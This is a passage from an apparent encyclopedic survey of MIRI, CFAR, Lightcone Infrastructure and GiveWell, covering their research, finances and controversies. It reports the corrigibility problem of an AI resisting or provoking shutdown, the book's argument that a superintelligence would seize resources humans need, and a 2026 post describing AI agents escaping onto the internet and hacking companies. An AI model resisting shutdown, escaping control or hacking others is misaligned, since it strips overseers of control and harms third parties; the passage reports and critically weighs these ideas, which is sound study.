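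Nobody knew in 2014 what an advanced AI would look like inside, so Soares and Fallenstein proposed studying idealised reasoners. They compared the problem to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess if it had unlimited computing power. The program was useless in practice, but it showed what engineers were trying to approximate. Before it, people could not say what a solution would be. The institute's researchers thought alignment was still at that earlier stage, because they could not have written a safe superintelligence even with an infinitely fast computer.

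One of their problems was how to build an AI that accepts being switched off. An AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. If its designers reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to provoke them into switching it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong looked for preferences that avoid both faults, but each candidate they examined failed in some way. The problem remained open, and AI companies still use the word "corrigible" for a system that accepts correction.

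### Betting on unproved facts

The institute's best-known mathematical result concerns uncertainty about logic. Ordinary probability theory suits coins and weather, but not questions that logic has already settled. For example, the definition of π determines whether a very distant digit that no one has calculated is a 7, so the textbook rules require a perfect reasoner to give the chance as exactly 0 or exactly 1. Anyone who has not done the calculation would sensibly say one in ten, but the textbook rules do not explain why that is a good answer.

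An AI would face this kind of uncertainty whenever it considered rewriting its own code or building a successor. It would need to predict what a program will do before running it, which is also a fact that logic settles in advance. It could insist on proof, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what it could prove. Roughly, a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI that relies on proof alone cannot be fully sure of a successor that reasons as it does.

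In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Soares and Andrew Critch, turned the question into one about markets. For each mathematical statement, they imagine a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner sets the price of each contract to the probability it assigns to that statement. A slow, reliable process proves a few more statements each day and settles their contracts, and the reasoner then adjusts its prices. Any computer program that runs reasonably fast can act as a trader, buying and selling at those prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

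Suppose a contract pays $1 if a particular digit of π is a 7, and the reasoner prices every such contract at 30 cents. A trader can sell it one, wait for someone to calculate the digit, and repeat with the next digit. After 1,000 digits, about 100 of which are 7s, the trader has collected $300 and paid out about $100, for a profit of about $200, and it can go on like this for ever. A logical inductor must therefore move its price towards 10 cents before anyone calculates the digits, assuming that 7s keep turning up a tenth of the time and that no fast program can predict where.

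The same test requires the reasoner to be consistent. If it prices a statement at 40 cents and the opposite statement at 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be certain of receiving a dollar. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that many sensible properties follow from passing this test. For example, a logical inductor learns to trust its own future estimates, which partly avoids the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses for a reasoner that relies on proof.

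They also proved that such a reasoner can exist by describing one. It takes all possible traders, gives each a limited budget and merges them into one. Each day it searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

The program is far too slow to use. It also improves only in the long run, with no guarantee of how good its estimate of a given statement will be by a given day. The larger gap for alignment is that the theory is about beliefs. A logical inductor could predict very accurately what a successor would do without having any preference for outcomes that are good for people. The result settled one of the questions that the institute's researchers had set themselves, but it didn't provide a way to choose or check an AI's goals.

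Outside opinion of the programme was mixed. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell criticised the institute at length in 2012. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed. A year later it gave considerably more, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had praised the logical induction paper.

### Research behind closed doors

In 2017 the institute began a new line of work that involved programmers as well as mathematicians. The following year Soares announced that its results would stay private by default. He worried that a better understanding of AI would help other people build it faster, and he wanted his staff to be free to think without first deciding what was safe to publish.

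MIRI (2025) reports that its yearly spending between 2019 and 2024 peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest. At the end of that year its leaders reported that the private research had "largely failed", and they scaled back until spending reached a low of $5.4 million in 2022. Few research organisations admit failure so openly. But the researchers had published so little that outsiders could not judge whether the ideas were wrong or merely unfinished, and other researchers could learn little from the attempt.

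The problem had also changed, because companies were building increasingly capable AI from neural networks, which learn from enormous amounts of data. The institute's theory of ideal reasoners gave those companies' engineers little they could use.

### The turn to public warning

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Because of the date, readers could take this as a joke, but *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes it as only ostensibly one. Yudkowsky's premise was that people would almost certainly fail to align AI in time. He proposed that they measure their dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale a project that doubles the odds earns one unit, whether it raises them from one in a million to two in a million or from one in ten to two in ten. He meant this to give people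 a reason to keep doing useful work even if they didn't believe it would succeed.

In 2023 the institute changed its leaders and its priorities. Malo Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president. Bourgon had started there as a program management analyst and risen to chief operating officer, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. In a statement to a US Senate forum that December, he said that people were nowhere near solving alignment and that solving it might take several generations. He added that the AI systems of the time did not threaten humanity's existence.

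Bourgon explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The institute would put policy and public communication first, continue some technical research, and press for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people. According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky now believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. The institute had moved far from its founders' plan. Yudkowsky had once written essays to find people who could solve alignment, but now doubted that any living person could.

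The institute's governance researchers then tried to show that a halt was feasible. MIRI's *Summary* of a May 2025 paper describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The researchers concluded that only one avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that scenario, countries build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use it.

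In November 2025 the same team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI and check compliance by tracking the specialised chips that training requires. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but leave current, safe uses of AI alone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better training methods could weaken the limits, since a lab that needs less computation could stay under the threshold. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

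### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares published their case for a general audience on 16 September 2025 in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers adjust trillions of numbers until a modern AI system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so the system is, in the book's phrase, "grown, not crafted". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it will therefore end up with goals its makers never chose. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants and yet produced people who use contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with alien goals would want resources that humans depend on, and would be able to take them. Engineers could not learn from this failure, as they usually do, because they would not survive it.

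The blunt title was deliberate. *Book Review*, by Scott Alexander, explains the institute's bet that people were tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to someone who said plainly what they believed. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky said that some readers might be put off, but someone had to say what was happening and see how the world responded.

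The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. According to the encyclopedia entry *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewers disagreed sharply. Stephen Marche, in the same newspaper, compared it to a Scientology manual, while *The Guardian* named it book of the day. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objected that the book made an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needed.

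*The Guardian*'s reviewer had more reservations than the honour suggests. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He added that a person can be overconfident, repeatedly predict doom, and still be right. The failed forecast is good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates and confidence, but it cannot refute an argument about how engineers train AI.

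*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) makes a more searching objection, that the book's claims cannot be tested because the only decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote it on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work and so has a stake in the answer. The objection holds for the final step, in which a superintelligence kills everyone, but researchers can test the earlier steps by observing whether today's systems acquire aims that their makers did not intend.

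A year after the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) thought that such evidence had arrived. Their September 2026 post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, described AI agents at OpenAI that had got out onto the internet that spring and hacked other companies in July. These events support the claim that companies cannot fully control what they train. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because the companies survived their mistakes and could study them. The book's critics disagree with it most about whether people will still get second chances once the systems are much more capable.

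### MIRI in late 2026

The institute expects its finances to be very strong for the next few years. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. The total was a little over half of the $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. These gifts roughly tripled the institute's reserves.

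The institute's budget for 2026 was about $8 million, of which it planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on running the organisation and $2.3 million on research. Most of the research was now on governance, and only a small amount of work on alignment remained.

MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that readers interested in those subjects will also read its warnings about extinction. The institute also published an article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, urging the US government to lead a global halt. In autumn 2026 Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, wrote a policy statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on the institute's behalf.

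MIRI's leaders have not softened their forecasts. *The Problem* (2024) says the institute's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. In October 2026 Soares estimated that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. He told an interviewer that he had not paid into his retirement account for ten years, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026). This is good evidence that he believes his forecast, though not that the forecast is accurate.

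The attention MIRI has received is easier to document than any results. Members of Congress told the institute that the book had influenced their thinking, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. But politicians risk little by praising a book in private, and MIRI wrote that it remained to be seen how much of this praise would lead to action. The United States and China have not signed any treaty like the one MIRI proposes.

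### Influence and results

The institute has failed by its own research goals, since it never built a friendly AI and its leaders gave up hope of working out in time how anyone else could. Critics within the community think it also misjudged where AI would come from. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* recalls that Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a self-improving program, mocked researchers who favoured neural networks, and played down the importance of computing power. The seed AI plan and the tax forms support the first of these claims. Large companies with enormous computers built the programs that now alarm the institute.

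Asked about the lessons of past projects, a staff member replied in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that different people had championed different projects, and that so many staff had come and gone that the institute was almost a new organisation. They also said that small, clear projects had worked out more often than large or vague ones, and that staff had judged the odds fairly accurately beforehand. This is plausible for individual projects, but it does not fully answer the criticism of Yudkowsky, who has been there throughout and whose view of AI shaped most of the projects.

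The institute has had more success in persuading others to work on the dangers of superintelligence, which hardly any AI researchers studied when it began. Several people who later led that work had spent time there or collaborated with its staff. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote a 2014 paper with its researchers, later led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger moved from the institute to Anthropic, where he leads a team that tests the company's alignment methods for weaknesses. Buck Shlegeris went on to run the safety laboratory Redwood Research. Some of them might have found the subject without the institute, but it was one of the few places that paid people to study it.

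The institute also helped people whose work it now wants to stop. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit and met Thiel, who became one of their first investors. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting many people interested in the subject, helping DeepMind to find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, and DeepMind might have found another investor. Still, the summits and essays spread the idea among ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and that whoever built it would decide the future. Some of them saw this as an opportunity rather than a warning.

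## The Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that teaches people to reason and plan better, mostly at residential workshops. Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit that runs the website LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, California. Both came directly out of the rationalist community. CFAR began as a project of the Singularity Institute, and Lightcone began as a project of CFAR.

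Yudkowsky's essays explained how people go wrong in their thinking, but reading them did not necessarily change a reader's habits. The 2011 minicamp was an attempt to teach better habits in person. In 2012 Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch turned it into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Galef, a writer and podcast host, became its president. Salamon had worked on the dangers of AI since 2008 and took up the Center at Yudkowsky's suggestion. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) recalls that about 20 people were working on the problem in 2008, together doing the equivalent of perhaps five full-time jobs. She wanted to give such people a community where they felt less alone.

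The Center therefore had two purposes from the start. It offered to teach better thinking to anyone who would pay, and its founders hoped some customers would go on to work on AI.

### Inside a workshop

A workshop lasts four and a half days. About 25 participants stay in a large house, usually in shared rooms, with up to a dozen staff and volunteers. They take small classes, practise techniques in pairs on problems from their own lives, and talk over meals and into the evening. From 2012 to 2020 the Center charged $3,900.

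Many of the techniques are simple. A trigger-action plan ties a new habit to something that already happens, such as "when I sit down at my desk, I will write down the day's main task". In a resolve cycle, the participant sets a five-minute timer and tries to solve a problem outright. In goal factoring, the participant lists everything they get out of an activity and asks whether there is an easier way to get each item.

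Double crux, which spread widely among rationalists and effective altruists, is a method for two people to work through a disagreement. Suppose Ana thinks her town should close its main street to cars, and Ben thinks it should not. They start by making the claim precise, for example a closure every Saturday for a year. Each then looks for a *crux*, a belief that would change their mind about the closure if they gave it up. Ana would drop the idea if the shops lost trade, and Ben would accept it if they did not, so the effect on trade is a crux for both of them. They stop arguing about the street and look for evidence about trade, perhaps from towns that have tried a closure. If that question is still too broad, they look for a crux beneath it.

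The method saves Ana and Ben from rebutting arguments that neither of them cares about. It works best when a single belief decides the matter. If Ben has four modest reasons for his view, losing any one of them might not change his mind, so he may have no crux.

### Do the workshops work?

The Center's own staff carried out its most detailed published evaluation. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared participants' survey answers from about a week before their workshop with their answers about a year later. Everyone who attended a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 could take part. The first survey had 196 respondents, with an average age of 27, and 135 of them completed the second.

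Keys expressed each change as an effect size, in standard deviations of the first survey's scores. An effect size of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 62nd. Of the 24 measures he tracked, 13 improved by more than chance would readily explain.

| Area | Improved (effect size) | No clear change |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Happiness (0.19), life satisfaction (0.17), satisfaction with romantic life (0.15) and with work (0.36), feeling less stuck (0.31) | Satisfaction with social life, social support |
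| Personality | Belief in one's ability to solve problems (0.16), emotional stability (0.13), conscientiousness (0.24), extraversion (0.12) | Growth mindset, openness, agreeableness, perfectionism |
| Behaviour | Finding useful techniques (0.34), emotions that help rather than hinder (0.41) | Useful conversations, a reasoning puzzle |
| Productivity | Motivation at work (0.24), approach to projects (0.45) | Hours worked, efficiency, income |

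Chance alone would produce about one such result across 24 measures, so participants did answer differently a year later. But nearly all the measures were self-reports, and Keys warned against relying on some of them. The workshop teaches people to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful, and the two largest effects in the table relate to those lessons, so participants may have learned which answers sound best.

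The survey is least informative about reasoning, the Center's main subject. Keys tested four common reasoning errors, but on three of them his participants showed no clear error even before the workshop, so he could not detect an improvement. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Participants were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% of those asked got it right, and afterwards 43% of a different group did, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

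Keys's study had no control group of similar people who did not attend. The Center's small randomised trial in 2012 had also found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they could solve problems. Keys judged a larger trial too expensive, because it would have meant finding people who wanted to come and keeping them away for a year.

Keys had no control group, so he could not rule out that participants would have improved anyway. People in their twenties change, and some may sign up when their lives are going badly and are likely to get better. On the first point, he cited published research in which conscientiousness rises by about 0.03 a year at that age, compared with the 0.24 he found. If the gains had come from time passing, participants who waited longer before the second survey would have improved more, but they had not. On the second point, his only evidence was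 a poll of the Center's staff, who thought on average that people arrived at a slightly better time in their lives than usual.

He also checked whether the 61 people who dropped out had benefited less. For the last two workshops, staff followed up until 88% had answered, and the average improvement matched that of the full sample. Even if everyone who dropped out had gained nothing, the effects would shrink by only about a third. These checks make it plausible that attending did something. They cannot separate the effect of the techniques from that of making new friends or being encouraged to spend several days on one's own problems, all of which Keys counted as effects of the workshop.

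### MetaMed

Applied rationality faced a harsher test from customers at MetaMed, a medical research company that Michael Vassar left the Singularity Institute to run in 2012. Its investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Peter Thiel. MetaMed charged thousands of dollars to have its staff, some of them rationalists, read the research on a patient's condition and report what the evidence supported. Doctors have little time to read and many published studies are unreliable, so a careful reader might find something a doctor had missed. Vassar told *Harper's Magazine* that he cared less about the medicine than about demonstrating that reason works.

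MetaMed closed in 2015. Zvi Mowshowitz, its chief executive and a co-founder, wrote afterwards that the company had offered better health, but most people wanted a symbol of it, the sense of having done what a responsible patient does. Sarah Constantin, who led the company's research, later argued that projects with goals outside the community should choose people by ordinary professional standards, and that the community should concentrate on looking after its members.

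Mowshowitz's explanation calls for some caution because it puts much of the blame on the customers. Patients could hardly judge the quality of a report before paying for it, and a sensible person might refuse to spend thousands of dollars on an unknown company's advice. MetaMed's failure is good evidence that careful reasoning about medicine did not make its founders good at selling it, but only weak evidence about the quality of the reports.

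### Recruiting for AI safety, and the pause

Galef stepped down as president at the end of 2016 and Salamon took her place, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. That December the Center announced that it would concentrate on people working to reduce existential risk from AI, making its second purpose official. Most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because the Center found recruits for MIRI or because they expected it to help in other ways. Many participants also paid for a workshop because they believed it would make them better effective altruists.

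Salamon now thinks that this distorted the workshops. She was constantly frightened about AI and looked for recruits while she taught. She was most interested in participants who had the mathematics or computing skills for safety research, or who seemed likely to donate or spread the community's culture. She was too tired to take much interest in people with other talents. Some staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and they sometimes used the Center's techniques to make colleagues push themselves harder.

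Salamon's deeper doubt, which she dates to 2020, was about how much anyone could learn from all this effort. She compares it to chess, where a player who chooses her own moves learns from each loss where her thinking went wrong, while a player who copies a friend's moves learns much less. Participants and staff had taken on habits and sacrifices because someone told them it would help with AI in the long run, and they had no way to check. She concluded that the work might have done more harm than good, and that few people involved would have been in a position to notice. She also came to fear that people who practise deferring to instructors about their own minds become easier for a cult leader to exploit.

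The Center was then inactive for about five years, apart from some smaller activities and four free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022. By then it had recorded about 1,900 attendances at its longer programmes, including repeat attendances.

### The return in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* announced a pilot workshop in California that November and another near Austin, Texas, in January. The Center now calls itself "a" Center for Applied Rationality to avoid suggesting that it is the only one. Fees range from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and participants who regret coming can ask for a refund two weeks after they get home.

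About two-thirds of the teaching is the old material. The rest draws on sources such as Christopher Alexander's writing on architecture and Friedrich Hayek's account of how knowledge is spread across an economy, which the instructors apply to the parts of a person's mind. In an exercise called Questing, participants take turns of about ten minutes as the "hero", who works on any problem they like, and the "sidekick", who helps only as the hero directs. Participants in the November workshop rated it the best activity. Salamon took this as a sign that the workshop had stopped doing things *to* people, since similar exercises in earlier years had left many feeling hurried or attacked.

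The Center no longer presents itself as a way to help with AI, and its instructors all work part time. Giving up its old selling point has a financial cost. In late 2025 it had $129,000, enough for about four months, and it lost about $28,400 on the November workshop. It also owns a venue in Bodega Bay, California, which Salamon expected to cost $285,000 in 2026 and to earn about $200,000 from other groups. If the new approach cannot cover its costs, she plans to close the Center rather than return to the old approach.

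Salamon expected about four workshops in 2026. After January, the Center scheduled its next workshop for 30 September to 4 October (*Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, 2026). On 3 December, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another for the following March. The Center has survived, but it is running fewer workshops than it planned. It has not published a new evaluation like that of 2015, and exit surveys cannot replace one because participants fill them in before they go home.

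### LessWrong rebuilt

While the Center was turning towards AI, LessWrong, the website that had supplied many of its participants, was declining. In 2017 Oliver Habryka, who had run the first EA Global conference, led a small team, volunteers at first, that rebuilt the site with new software. The Center held the team's money and employed its staff. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, when it was expanding beyond websites. It later spun out of the Center as a separate charity, and Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* reports that many of the staff moved with it. Its founders were already members of the community.

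Habryka (2024), in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, reports that most measures of activity on the rebuilt site were four to five times higher than in 2017 and about double the old site's peak. Traffic jumped in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT, fell back, and rose again in 2025, when about 4.2 million people visited. Chatbots now send the site many readers, but they also write a large share of submissions, and moderators have had to build tools to screen them.

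Habryka accepts that traffic is weak evidence of whether LessWrong makes anyone reason better. He prefers to judge the site by whether its writers noticed important subjects early, and cites AI, cryptocurrency, the COVID-19 pandemic and the unreliability of published psychology as examples. The list is impressive, but he compiled it in hindsight, and a fair assessment would also count the subjects that excited LessWrong and turned out to be unimportant.

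The team also opened the AI Alignment Forum in 2018, a site for research on making AI pursue the goals people intend. Until then, newcomers to the field had to talk to a few researchers or spend over 200 hours reading what was in print. Habryka estimates that by 2020 a newcomer could learn the main ideas in 20 to 30 hours. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, judged that the forum had improved the field's teaching material from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. Some influential work appeared there first, including Paul Christiano's essay on how AI could go wrong gradually, without a sudden takeover.

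In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people whose work it valued, many of them in AI safety, what had helped them get there. It divided each organisation's costs by the credit respondents gave it, weighted by the importance of their work. A unit of credit cost $46 at LessWrong, $88 at the careers service 80,000 Hours and $273 at the Center for Applied Rationality. This comparison favours a website written by volunteers over a residential course. The survey also went only to people who had ended up doing work that Open Philanthropy admired, so it left out anyone whom these organisations had put off or harmed.

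Lightcone has since built websites for other people's projects, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years. Readers viewed the *AI 2027* website more than nine million times that year. Habryka thinks the scenario's dates are too early but is glad it exists.

### Lighthaven and the money

LessWrong's users told the team that difficulty finding collaborators held them back more than any missing feature on the site. Lightcone first ran an office in downtown Berkeley, then bought a hotel there for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it into Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet for conferences and research programmes. It has many small seating areas, indoors and out, because Habryka noticed that people at ordinary conferences end up standing in corridors in groups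 too large for anyone to say much. Groups at Lighthaven tend to split up when they reach about eight people.

Other organisations run most of the events. Lightcone's own include LessOnline, a festival for bloggers that drew over 600 people in 2025, and Inkhaven, where 41 writers paid to spend November 2025 publishing a post every day.

Lighthaven nearly pays for itself, but $1 million a year in mortgage interest keeps it running at a loss. In 2024 it earned $1.8 million and cost $2.6 million. Habryka expected it to break even in 2025. It earned about $3.2 million that year, more than he forecast, but cost $3.6 million. LessWrong and the other projects cost another $1.7 million and have hardly any income. Lightcone also had to pay its 2024 interest late, in 2025, which brought the amount it needed from donors that year to $3.1 million.

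Those donors have become harder to find. Lightcone spent about $8 million a year when money from FTX and Open Philanthropy was plentiful. It later had to settle with FTX's bankruptcy estate, and Open Philanthropy stopped funding it in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Tallinn, still supported it but could cover only part of the cost. For 2026 Habryka asked for $2 million and warned that with less than $1.4 million he would probably close the organisation and begin selling Lighthaven. By June 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that minimum. Lighthaven was still open in September.

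### Complaints about conduct and insularity

The most serious complaint about the Center's return came from Duncan Sabien, who worked there from 2015 to 2019, ran its curriculum and wrote its handbook. In a comment on the September 2025 announcement, he wrote that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He argued that workshop participants are vulnerable because they spend days away from home questioning their habits under instructors of higher status. He said he had seen some staff put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests. He thought this had been no problem for more than 95% of participants, but that some of the same staff could not be trusted with the rest.

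Sabien would not describe particular incidents, and other commenters objected that nobody could answer an accusation without details. A second critic, who had found the Center's early work very helpful, remembered its staff as too slow to let newcomers help shape what the group believed. Salamon has conceded much of the general charge in her account of the old workshops, and she told potential donors about Sabien's warning. She reports that the November workshop felt different to the staff, and the Center now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come. Sabien had said in advance that he would give little weight to assurances from the people concerned. The two sides disagree about whether those people have changed, and outsiders have little evidence beyond what each side says.

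In 2018 the Center announced that Michael Smith, one of its founders, would no longer have a staff or volunteer role but could stay in its alumni network. In 2025 Salamon wrote that she was considering bringing him back as an instructor. She disclosed this in a fundraising appeal so that people who objected could decline to donate.

The Center also faced hostility from a breakaway group that journalists later named the Zizians. In November 2019 police arrested four of its members, who wore Guy Fawkes masks and had allegedly blocked the entrance to a retreat in Sonoma County where the Center was holding an event. Their flyers accused the Center's leader of discriminating against trans women, and the Center of failing to develop worthwhile new techniques. By January 2025 investigators had named people linked to the group as suspects or persons of interest in four killings.

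Outsiders more often complain that the community is insular. A reporter for *The New York Times Magazine* attended a workshop and found some techniques useful, but disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy. A decade later, *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026) described an evening at Lighthaven among people enjoying "the world they have created for themselves". The article is a satirical sketch of one visit, but Salamon, an insider, makes a similar point. She remembers the readers of Overcoming Bias before 2011 as a broad group with no common doctrine, and thinks that the Center helped to narrow it.

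Lightcone's critics object more to its leadership and its costs. Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, urged people not to donate, arguing that Habryka puts personal conflicts above shared goals and that running LessWrong costs far less than Lightcone spends. Habryka reprinted the criticism alongside endorsements in his next appeal for funds. In 2024 he had already written that the wider community might be doing about as much harm as good.

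Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, has raised a different worry, that governments might have listened sooner to warnings about the dangers of AI from eminent professors than from "nerdy weirdos like many of us here". If so, he wrote, it might have been better had LessWrong never existed. He and his wife still gave Lightcone $10,000.

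## GiveWell

GiveWell is a nonprofit in San Francisco that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, publishes its reasoning and directs donors' money to them. Most of the money goes to health programmes in poor countries. Unlike the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone, it did not grow out of LessWrong.

### Eight friends with money to give

In August 2006 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, set up a charity club with six friends from the finance industry. Each member picked a cause and compared the charities working on it. They found that charities rarely published useful information about what they did and whether it worked. Members asked private foundations to share their findings, but the foundations refused, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. Hassenfeld questioned clean-water charities and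 classed their reactions as hostile, dumbfounded or grateful.

Karnofsky split his 2006 donations, a little over $9,000, among seven charities. In a blog post quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of GiveWell*, he wrote that the choice was "based on about .01% of the information I wish I had". He also criticised the usual practice of rating charities by the share of their income spent on overheads. He argued that this figure can be used to identify a very wasteful charity but doesn't show whether the charity's work helps anyone.

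The founders published a business plan in April 2007. Karnofsky left his job that month, and Hassenfeld left his in August. Former coworkers gave them $300,000 to start. Greg Jensen, who had supervised both men, became a major GiveWell donor and served on its board. The founders first met rationalists in 2007, but the club was already running by then, and its purpose came from its members' frustration as donors.

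GiveWell promised a grant of $25,000 to the best charity in each of five causes. Fifty-nine charities applied, but only 15 supplied adequate information. The board was confident in two of the applicants that saved lives in Africa but had little confidence in any that fought global poverty. Because it had promised one equal grant per cause, the second life-saving charity got nothing. Applicants found the forms burdensome, and the founders learned more from independent research than from the answers, as GiveWell later acknowledged in a public list of its mistakes. From then on the staff looked first for kinds of programme that research supported and then for charities that ran them.

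### Covert self-promotion

On 20 December 2007 *The New York Times* published an article about the two founders. Eleven days later, users of the discussion site MetaFilter caught Karnofsky promoting GiveWell while hiding his identity. He had asked online where to find good information about charities, then answered his own question by recommending GiveWell. The users collected the evidence in a thread called *GiveWell, or Give 'em Hell?* (2007). He had also criticised other charities in some anonymous comments, according to Alliance magazine's *GiveWell in turmoil after 'horrible lapse of judgement' by founders*.

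Karnofsky apologised the same day on GiveWell's blog. A reader commenting on the apology praised him for owning up and said he should disclose any other cases (GiveWell, 2007). The following week Hassenfeld admitted to the board that he too had posted about GiveWell, as recently as the day MetaFilter exposed Karnofsky. GiveWell published the board's findings on Hassenfeld on 11 January (GiveWell, 2008).

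The board called the deception "indefensible" in a statement from GiveWell (2008) and removed Karnofsky as executive director from 3 January. He became a programme officer and could no longer speak for the organisation. The board also fined each founder $5,000 of salary. GiveWell explained in answers to common questions that Karnofsky's fine paid for his professional training and Hassenfeld's went towards grants. The board offered donors their money back, published a recording of its meeting and set up a committee to check the founders' work every two weeks.

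This was a severe lapse for an organisation whose selling point was honesty, and one reader commented that "Givewell is toast". The board's punishment was public and specific, but both men stayed at GiveWell, and Karnofsky later returned to the leadership, where he remained until 2017. Donors came back. GiveWell's website handled $35,021 in donations in 2008, $143,013 in 2009 and $1.3 million in 2011. By 2015 the staff could trace about $100 million in donations to their recommendations.

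### From a trial to a multiple

GiveWell's staff start with research on a type of programme, preferably randomised trials. These trials assign people by chance to receive the programme or go without, so a difference between the two groups probably comes from the programme. The staff then work out the cost of reaching one person.

GiveWell's calculation for seasonal malaria chemoprevention is short enough to show how this works. Health workers give young children preventive medicine every month during the season when malaria spreads fastest. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* gives a 2024 estimate for the charity Malaria Consortium in Nigeria. A monthly course cost $1.37 and the average child received 4.4 courses, so protecting one child for a season cost about $6. GiveWell estimated that 70% of malaria deaths occur during the season and that the medicine cuts those deaths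 by 46%, so it would prevent about 32% of a year's malaria deaths.

GiveWell estimated a cost of $3,000 per life saved, or one life for about every 500 children treated. For this estimate to hold, roughly 0.6% of untreated children in those areas would have to die of malaria each year, leaving aside what other funders would have done. In a place with half as much malaria, the same medicine would cost about $6,000 per life saved, so GiveWell chooses regions as well as charities.

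Programmes often work better in trials because researchers supervise them closely, so GiveWell's staff adjust the results. For mosquito nets, they estimate how much protection a charity's nets give compared with those in the trials, and how much malaria there would be without them. The medicine's effect depends heavily on whether parents give the second and third doses at home. GiveWell explained in September 2026 that it is paying for blood tests in Burkina Faso to check this, because parents may tell surveyors they gave doses they actually forgot.

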